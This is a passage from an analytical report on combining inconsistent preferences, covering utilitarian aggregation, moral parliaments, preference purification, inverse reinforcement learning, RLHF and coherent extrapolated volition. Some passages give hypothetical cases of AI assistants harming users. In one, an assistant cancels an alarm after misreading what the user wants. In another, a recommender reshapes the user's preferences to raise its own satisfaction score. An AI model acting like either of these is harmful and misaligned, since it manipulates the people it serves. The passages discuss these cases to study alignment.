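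A second slice of cake is usually worth less than the first, which answers most of the objection for money and food. If each person's utility is the square root of their share, an equal split between two people gives a total of 1.41, while giving everything to one person gives 1. Even with weights of 2 and 1, the weighted total is highest when Ben, who has the lower weight, gets a fifth of the cake.

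The sum of people's utilities still isn't fair in general, because the shapes of their utility curves come from their attitudes to risk. Suppose Anna and Ben divide a cake, and Anna's utility is the square root of her share while Ben's equals his share. With equal weights, the total is highest when Anna gets a quarter of the cake. But she may enjoy cake as much as Ben does and only dislike gambling for it.

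If two people's utilities are proportional to their shares of a cake, each person is indifferent between half the cake and an even chance of all of it. A group that respects this indifference must consider an equal split and a coin toss for the whole cake equally good. If the group also prefers an equal split to giving either person everything, it must prefer the coin toss to both of its possible results, which violates independence.

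The economist Peter Diamond defended this kind of preference in 1967, using things that people can't divide. Say Anna and Ben both want the last place in a race, and each has a utility of 1 for getting it and 0 otherwise. The sum is 1 whether Anna gets it, Ben gets it or they toss a coin. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. He accepted the axiom for individuals but not for groups. Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin than give her one treat to either child outright, has the same preference.

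One can save the axiom by counting fairness as part of the outcome. If being passed over without a toss lowers Ben's utility from 0 to −0.2, the total utility of giving Anna the place outright is 0.8, while that of the toss is still 1. The group then prefers the toss and obeys every axiom. People often mind how others reach a decision, so this redescription of the outcome is plausible and much easier to defend than most.

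However, this reply works only if somebody minds unfairness. If Anna and Ben care only about who runs, they are both indifferent between Anna getting the place after a toss and getting it outright. A group that still prefers the toss because it is fairer has a preference although all its members are indifferent, which contradicts Harsanyi's third assumption. So anyone who thinks fairness matters even when nobody minds unfairness has to reject one of his assumptions, but can choose which.

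### Opposed preferences as predictions

Replacing utility functions with preference distributions changes how the group uses a coin flip. The two examples below are unpublished calculations made for this report. Anna's preference distribution assigns 0.9 to running and 0.1 to television, and Ben's assigns the reverse.

If we add their log utilities, running scores ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 = −2.41. Television and a coin toss between the two score the same, so the group is indifferent. If we average the two distributions, the group's p\* assigns probability 0.5 to each activity. Choosing either activity outright then has a KL divergence of 0.693 from p\*, while the coin toss has a divergence of 0, so a group that minimises KL divergence strictly prefers the toss.

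The group's preference for tossing a coin comes from the entropy term, which also made Anna draw a card. It resembles Diamond's preference but has nothing to do with fairness, since someone living alone whose p\* gave 0.5 to each activity would also want to toss a coin. The averaging isn't responsible either, because a group that had the same p\* but maximised expected utility would be indifferent.

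Matching an averaged distribution can even override what everyone wants. Add a short run followed by television, which both of them like fairly well.

| | Run | Television | Short run, then television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's p\* | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Ben's p\* | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Measured against the average of Anna's and Ben's distributions, the compromise has a divergence of 0.92 and a coin toss between the two extremes has 0.51, so the group prefers the toss. But measured against either person's own distribution, the compromise has a divergence of 0.92 and the toss has 1.10, so Anna and Ben each prefer the compromise. They also prefer it if they maximise expected utility instead. Averaging their distributions loses information about how strongly each wants to avoid the other's favourite. Adding their log utilities preserves this information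 and results in the compromise.

Published models of groups in active inference can avoid this problem by not giving the group a preference distribution. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (Hartwig and Peters, 2021) describes two agents, Ego and Alter, each with three possible actions, one of them hostile. Ego's preference distribution covers the nine combinations of actions and gives a probability of 0.22 to exploiting Alter. Ego can choose one of the three actions or agree to an enforceable contract that rules out hostility on both sides. Ego agrees to the contract because it has the lowest KL divergence. If the probability given to exploiting Alter is 0.24 instead, Ego has no clear best choice, and if it is 0.35, Ego refuses the contract.

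The example shows that agents with conflicting aims can find a rule worth accepting. But much of the agreement comes from how the example is set up. Alter is a copy of Ego, so if one wants the contract, the other does too. Ego also knows nothing about Alter's preferences and predicts that Alter's three actions are equally likely. The contract leaves four combinations possible, whereas choosing a single action leaves three, so some of the contract's appeal may come from its higher entropy. Hartwig and Peters suggest that living in a society that values cooperation can shift an agent's preferences towards it, reducing conflict by making people's aims more alike.

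Agents in repeated games can learn about each other instead of starting with the same preferences. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how an active inference agent could infer an opponent's hidden intentions and update its predictions after each round. The review covers games in which the players' interests are opposed, partly shared or identical, so the framework can represent conflicting aims, although Yuan and colleagues leave much of the testing to future research. Predicting what an opponent will do is a different task from deciding what the two players should want together.

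### A parliament with random ballots

Each flatmate could write their favourite evening on a slip of paper, and the group could draw one at random. This *random ballot* gives the group a consistent procedure but no ranking of its own. On each pair of options, the majority's choice wins two thirds of the time, so the results can look circular, as with Anna's choices on the bus loop, even though every ranking selected at random is transitive.

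*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a 2006 suggestion by Nick Bostrom into a related method for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this *proportional chances voting*.

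The lottery encourages compromise, as it did between Anna's subagents, because even a majority can lose. If 60 delegates want option A and 40 want option B, the 60 have a 40 per cent chance of ending up with B, so they should accept a compromise they like nearly as much as A. Under ordinary voting, they would be sure of getting A and would have no reason to compromise.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing her dinner. She gives a probability of 40 per cent to a theory on which only human welfare counts, which favours pork pie, and 30 per cent to one that counts pigs but not clams, which favours linguine with clams. A theory that counts all animals gets 10 per cent and favours lentil curry. The remaining 20 per cent goes to a prohibition on pork, which permits the linguine and the curry. Kira eats the pie if she follows the most probable theory, and the linguine if she chooses the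 dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think a parliament of delegates representing these theories would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it.

A weighted sum often misses such compromises. Suppose two theories score one option at 10 and 1, another at 1 and 10, and a compromise at 5 each. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme options scores at least 5.5, so the compromise never wins. If it scored 6 each, it would win only when both weights were between 4/9 and 5/9. An improbable theory can also dominate the sum if the stakes are enormous under it, as with a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. In the parliament, a theory's influence depends on its number of delegates, so nobody has to compare the theories' stakes on a common scale.

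Divisible resources allow a simpler way to give every theory some influence. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses splitting donations between charities in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend them. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost everyone opposed. Newberry and Ord therefore let the delegates bargain as though a lottery will decide, and then choose the option with the most votes. Imaginary delegates can be kept from knowing this, but flatmates would soon notice and stop offering compromises. The final vote also brings back Condorcet's circle when three equally probable theories rank three options as the flatmates do. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect.

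Deciding one question at a time can also leave every party worse off. Imagine three proposals for the flat, each of which gives two of the flatmates 1 unit of utility and takes 5 from the third, with a different person losing each time. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, and together they leave all three flatmates 3 units worse off. If the flatmates had considered the proposals together, they could have traded votes and rejected them all. Newberry and Ord agree that a parliament could avoid such losses by making every decision in a person's life at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide. They recommend using it for particular decisions with serious moral stakes, and accept that those decisions may not be consistent with one another.

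## What goes wrong, and what is gained, when coherence is assumed

Kira can decide each dinner separately and accept that her decisions may be inconsistent. A health ministry or a company training a chatbot for millions of people can't easily do that. They usually want a single ranking they can apply repeatedly, so they try to infer one from people's choices even when those choices conflict.

### Correcting people's choices

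Suppose customers in a cafeteria take more of whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so she will influence what they eat whether she means to or not. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this case to argue for *nudges*, which change how options appear but not the options. They want the director to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". But customers who take cake when cake is at the front, and fruit when fruit is, haven't shown her which they judge better.

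Thaler and Sunstein answer by asking what the customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. An economist who uses it treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes, and judges policies by how well they satisfy these corrected preferences.

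Sometimes the correction is easy. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, because price gives an objective ranking of the tariffs. Other cases have no such ranking. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it back wanted $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is hardly a reason to value it twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers choosing free snacks for delivery a week later were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, and it isn't obvious what time of day is the right time to ask them.

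In 2001, the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed a way to calculate corrected preferences. Suppose a surgeon must decide whether to operate on an unconscious patient. The operation has an 80 per cent chance of restoring full health, with a utility of 1, and otherwise leads to the worst outcome, with a utility of 0. Without the operation, she stays in moderate health. In an earlier survey, she said she would take such a gamble only if the chance of full health was at least 90 per cent. If she maximises expected utility, moderate health has a utility of 0.9 for her, which is higher than the operation's expected utility of 0.8, so the surgeon shouldn't operate.

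But people often treat a high probability as if it were lower. *Prospect theory*, which describes many risky choices better than expected utility does, models this with decision weights. If the patient gives a 90 per cent chance a weight of 0.7, moderate health has a utility of 0.7. Bleichrodt and colleagues would keep this utility but replace the weight with the true probability. The operation then scores 0.8, which is higher than 0.7, so the surgeon goes ahead, although the patient said she would refuse at those odds.

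Infante and colleagues ask what mistake she made. The survey told her the probabilities, and she didn't mistake 90 per cent for 70. The weights describe a pattern in her answers, which looks like false belief only if we assume she was trying to maximise expected utility.

### The agent inside the person

According to Infante and colleagues, economists who purify preferences act as if each person had an *inner rational agent* with coherent preferences, trapped inside a shell of human psychology that distorts its actions. To test this idea, they imagine Joe, an ordinary man who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. They ask whether the position of the cake would still affect SuperReasoner.

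If reasoning alone could settle whether the fruit or the cake was better, the order in which they were displayed wouldn't affect SuperReasoner's choice. But he may know exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and still find nothing that determines how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination towards whatever is at the front. We could insist that a rational person must have a complete ranking, but then SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would make little sense to call it Joe's true preference.

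When Savage first saw Allais's choices, he chose the common pair of options that violates his own axioms. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, decided that he preferred the certain prize, and changed his second choice to match. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Someone else who accepted the same axioms might have changed the first choice instead.

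Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can then say he would be better off eating fruit instead, without imagining an agent inside him who weighs everything up.

*'On the Econ within'*, a reply by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), describes Joe in two situations. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. When he is hungry in the cafeteria, he thinks life should have room for small, spontaneous pleasures. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. If we asked Joe which of the two is his true self, his answer might depend on where he was at the time.

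This is a good argument against assuming that a true preference always exists, but it is weaker when the evidence strongly favors one option. If Joe regrets the cake nine times out of ten and hardly ever regrets the fruit, the director has a reason to put the fruit in front, whatever she believes about inner agents.

### Why policy needs some standard

Even if Joe has no true preference, the director still has to arrange the counter. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* points out that nobody can call a choice flawed without some standard of correctness. It gives up purified preferences as that standard, because people construct their preferences when they face a choice, but it defends another way to judge whether they are choosing badly. *Behavioral welfare economics* looks for a working principle that people can accept while still disagreeing about the fundamental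 questions.

One such principle, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, would count a preference only if it stays the same however the options are presented, and would ignore choices people made when they couldn't properly attend to or process the information. If Joe always prefers both cake and fruit to a stale sandwich, the director can rely on that. The principle avoids inventing a ranking of cake and fruit, but this leaves her without advice in the case where she wanted it. Bernheim has since developed the approach in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016), which proposes revised premises for welfare economics and defends the resulting framework as practical.

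A defender of purification could also drop the inner agent and define Joe's purified preferences as those he would have if they were coherent, which requires no special process in his head. But there may be many ways to make his preferences coherent, just as Anna could replace her circular preferences with any of six rankings, and the definition doesn't determine which to use.

Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could keep the calculations but stop claiming to have found anyone's real preferences, an approach they call *regularisation*. An economist who models where unemployed people live has to assign someone with two homes to one place, but she needn't believe that either is the real home. Similarly, the surgeon could use corrected utilities because she has to decide quickly from imperfect data. This seems the most defensible use of the method, but advocates of nudging who adopt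 it can no longer say that they are only giving people what they really want. In *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, Sugden (2018) argues that Thaler and Sunstein already switch between two interpretations of the title phrase. He would prefer a standard based on people's opportunities to choose, since people who know that their choices depend on context might still want officials to respect those choices.

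The standard also determines what counts as a mistake. An economist who accepts expected utility would correct Anna for preferring to draw a card over going for a run, while one who accepts minimising KL divergence would correct her if she refused to draw. Kuhn notes that the consequences for welfare economics would be enormous if expected utility turned out to capture only a small part of optimal behaviour.

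### Inferring what someone wants from what she does

Researchers who build AI systems often have to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Most assume people are noisy maximisers who follow the Boltzmann model, in which a higher β means someone chooses the better option more reliably. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note in the model's favour that it adds as few assumptions as possible to certain facts about behaviour, and that researchers have extended it to direct comparisons and even to what people say.

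Anna watched television on four evenings out of five. Under this model, odds of four to one imply that β times the gap in utility between television and running is ln 4, or about 1.39. Several accounts of her fit equally well:

- Television is better for her by 1, and β is 1.39.
- Television is better by 10, and β is 0.139, so she cares much more and chooses much more carelessly.
- Running is better by 1, and β is −1.39, so she tends to choose what she likes less.
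- She has no preference at all, and a habit makes her watch television 80 per cent of the time.

Most researchers rule out the third account by assuming that β is positive. That is sensible, but they didn't learn it from Anna's evenings.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann divide an explanation of behaviour into a *reward function*, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the agent's mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observations of the same person therefore can't determine both her values and her errors.

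Armstrong and Mindermann showed that picking the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, isn't enough to work out what Anna wants. One very simple explanation is that she wants to do exactly what she does. Another, almost as simple, is that she perfectly pursues the opposite of what she wants. A realistic explanation, in which she wants to be fit but is tired and has bad habits, is probably more complicated than either.

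All these accounts can make the same predictions about Anna's evenings, so the difference might not matter for predicting how often she will be at home, but it matters a great deal to an assistant that has to decide whether to renew her television subscription or put her running shoes by the door.

The result leaves open the possibility of knowing what other people want, but it shows that we need some assumption about values or mistakes that behaviour alone can't supply. People share many such assumptions. If Anna stubs her toe and swears, they assume she did it by accident. Some researchers have listed known biases and allowed for them, but they will then mistake any bias missing from the list for a value. If the list leaves out habit, and Anna keeps watching television out of habit instead of using the park beside her new flat, they will conclude that she prefers television. Others have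 tried to learn people's biases and preferences together, but this also works only if they restrict what the biases can be.

### Someone who brings about the failure he expects

Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* describes someone who strongly predicts failure and acts to bring it about, which shows how misleading an inferred utility function could be. Suppose Ben's generative model assigns a probability of 0.95 to his failing an exam. Failing then has a surprisal of 0.05 and passing has a surprisal of 3.0, so he can expect less surprise if he doesn't study. An observer who treats the logarithms of these probabilities as utilities will conclude that Ben wants to fail. An assistant that acted on this conclusion might cancel his alarm on the morning of the exam to help him fail.

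A careful utility theorist could explain Ben's behaviour differently. Suppose passing has a utility of 10 for him, the effort of studying has a utility of −1, and he thinks he would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing if he studied. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so he stays in bed, although he would love to pass. On this account, the observer was wrong to ignore Ben's pessimism, but not wrong to give him a utility function.

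The two explanations differ about what Ben would do if his teacher offered him a second chance with a pass almost guaranteed. The pessimist would take it, but someone who acts to confirm his prediction might find a reason not to turn up. Kulveit doesn't report any cases, so we don't know how many people are like this. In current versions of active inference, Ben could expect to fail and still prefer to pass.

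A commenter on Kulveit's post doubted that predictive processing creates any new difficulty here. In Jeffrey's theory, different combinations of optimism and desires can already fit the same preferences. But Kulveit's example adds the practical point that an observer who infers the wrong combination could help bring about what someone dreads.

### Choosing which part of a person to ask

An observer could avoid some of these problems by asking. But if a mind has several parts with different aims, the question can affect which part most influences the answer. Anna will talk about running if she is asked on Sunday what kind of person she wants to be, but she will say yes if she is asked at nine on Friday, as the credits roll, whether she would like another episode. Kulveit points out that an AI system that chooses its own questions would have a lot of power over the values it found.

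Always asking Anna on Sunday wouldn't necessarily be fairer. If much of people's conscious thought goes into justifying themselves to others, her Sunday answers may mostly reflect what her society approves of. Kulveit also suspects that many individual preferences are really preferences for wanting what other people want. To understand those, an observer would have to study Anna's friends too.

Kulveit returned to this subject with Rose Hadshar in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023). Researchers often describe their aim as an AI system that does what a person wants, but this is incomplete if the person's wants conflict and nobody has said how the system should treat the conflict. Asking Anna how to settle her conflict may not help, because the parts of her that disagree about television may also disagree about how to settle it.

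Making Anna coherent isn't always good for her, either. Kulveit suggests that if a system of subagents were put under strong pressure to behave like a utility maximiser, one part might take control and wipe out the others. If Anna never wanted to rest again, she would have fewer inner conflicts, but it is far from clear that she would be better off.

An AI system can also change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Suppose a good run is worth 10 to Anna and an evening of television 6, but a few months of clever recommendations would make television worth 12. A system that maximises her satisfaction by her later standards would score higher by making those recommendations. Using only her present standards removes that incentive, but may also discourage changes she would welcome, such as learning to like swimming. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024),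 Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define success when preferences change, and found that each one either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious.

For many tasks, assuming that a person has one fixed set of preferences does little harm. If Anna asks for the cheapest train that arrives before noon, her preferences probably don't conflict, and they won't change before she gets the ticket. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can be suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, but they object to using one for the whole of a person's life.

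### Averaging the feedback of people who disagree

Companies train chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then fit a model, usually with the Boltzmann formula, that scores every answer, and train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. This method assumes that one set of scores can represent everybody.

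Suppose a hundred people compare two snack recipes, one with peanuts and one without. Eighty slightly prefer the peanuts, and twenty are allergic. The peanut recipe wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, so its score is higher by ln 4. We would infer the same gap from Anna choosing television on four evenings out of five, although her choices varied and each of these hundred people always chooses the same recipe. If the peanuts benefit each person who likes them by 1 and harm each allergic person by 50, the total gain is only 80 and the total loss is 1,000. The peanut recipe still scores higher because the comparisons record which recipe each person prefers, but not by how much.

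Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call a factor like the allergy *hidden context*, because it affects people's answers but isn't among the model's inputs. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), they proved that standard methods rank answers by Borda counting when they ignore hidden context. These methods therefore make a social choice of the kind Arrow studied, though nobody chose the voting rule. Borda counting rewards strategic voting, so the people who give feedback have a reason to misreport what they think.

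They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can show that people disagree, so the chatbot could ask about allergies before it suggests a recipe. When they tried this on chatbot training data, the method detected hidden context and made the resulting system harder to trick into harmful answers. The method doesn't determine whose wishes should prevail when asking can't satisfy everyone.

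Collecting more feedback won't necessarily help. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who volunteer their opinions may differ systematically from those who don't, and that a larger sample doesn't remove this bias. The resulting values may also be incoherent. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which language models showed a coherent pattern of human values only if researchers first gave them a description of a person to imitate.

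Averaging people's preferences into a single score is defensible where they largely agree. Most people want an answer to be accurate, relevant and free of spelling mistakes, and a single score captures this with little effort. Averaging becomes a problem when companies use the same score for questions on which people disagree and treat the disagreement as noise.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

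In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious way to combine people's values. He suggested that a very powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It should do so only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere".

The proposal assumes that people's present disagreements come largely from ignorance, hasty thinking and separate histories, so that enough of them would disappear under better conditions. Arrow's theorem needn't rule the proposal out, because the theorem applies to procedures that must work for any set of rankings, and the rankings of wiser people might be more alike.

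Where people's improved wishes still conflict, Yudkowsky wanted the system mostly to hold back. He thought it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and more agreement the more narrowly it steered the future. For example, it could prevent a plague if nearly everyone's improved wishes opposed one, but it would let people decide how religious a society should be if their improved wishes were split.

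This is more modest than preference purification, which needs a complete ranking even where Joe has none. But SuperReasoner is Joe with more knowledge and faster thinking, and those changes need not settle his choice between cake and fruit. Billions of SuperReasoners could remain just as undecided, each in a different way. Holding back isn't neutral, because it favours whatever is already happening, much as Wentworth's committee kept whichever evening it had started.

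Someone also has to decide how to do the extrapolation, because people might reach different conclusions if they learned the facts in a different order or talked to different neighbours. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating people as they would wish to be extrapolated, which helps if they have compatible wishes about it. Kulveit and Hadshar's worry applies here too, since long reflection may simply give the reflecting part of a person more power over the rest.

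The proposal's main advantage is that it leaves room for people to discover that they are wrong. A system that averaged everyone's opinions in 1700 might have locked in slavery. But nobody has shown how to calculate what people would want under such different conditions, or whether it can be done.

### Imitation, axioms and roles

Ratoff claims that a predictive AI system would learn to behave as people do. Since human behaviour is mostly moral, the system would learn human morality without anyone writing it down. This suggests that nobody would have to make human values coherent first, because the system could copy people's inconsistencies too.

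Critics also object that a pure imitator would be safe mainly because it would be no more useful than an average person. People who build a very capable system want it to do things that people can't, such as curing a disease that no doctor has been able to cure. For that, the designers would have to give it a target that isn't in the record of human behaviour, and they would then be choosing its goals again. The record is also a poor guide to how people would behave with powers that nobody has had.

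Rodemann and colleagues argue that people are reasonably good at defining rational axioms but rather bad at following them, so AI developers should rely less on what people do and more on explicit rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment partly supports this, although the evidence that people will correct their choices to fit an axiom is much weaker for independence than for transitivity. Stated axioms are also easier to inspect than an average of opinions. But they don't determine whether health matters more than comfort, so developers who want rules about that have to get them from somebody.

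Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may learn to focus on caring for the whole person and speaking up for patients, while physicians concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. Both professions accept principles such as doing no harm, but averaging their preferences would blur this difference in focus. A tool for nurses could instead follow different standards from a tool for physicians.

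This requires much less coherence, because people can agree on what a referee should do without agreeing on who should win. It works best when the role is narrow. Standards for a general-purpose assistant, which might advise one person on her career, marriage and politics, could be almost as hard to agree on as values themselves. Negotiation also takes time and organisation, and Li warns that it could deepen inequality if some communities have less of either. She cites a 2024 study in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States wanted rules that differed from those of AI developers.

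Anna, Ben and Chloe could probably agree that an assistant that books things for the flat should show them all the same prices, ask before spending money, and keep their messages private. They can agree on these rules even if their preferences for the evening still form a cycle. If Anna wants the car to drive to the park and Ben wants it at the same time, they could adopt the rule that whoever asks first gets it. Sometimes the person who needed the car less will get it, but nobody will have to compare Anna's run with Ben's evening out.
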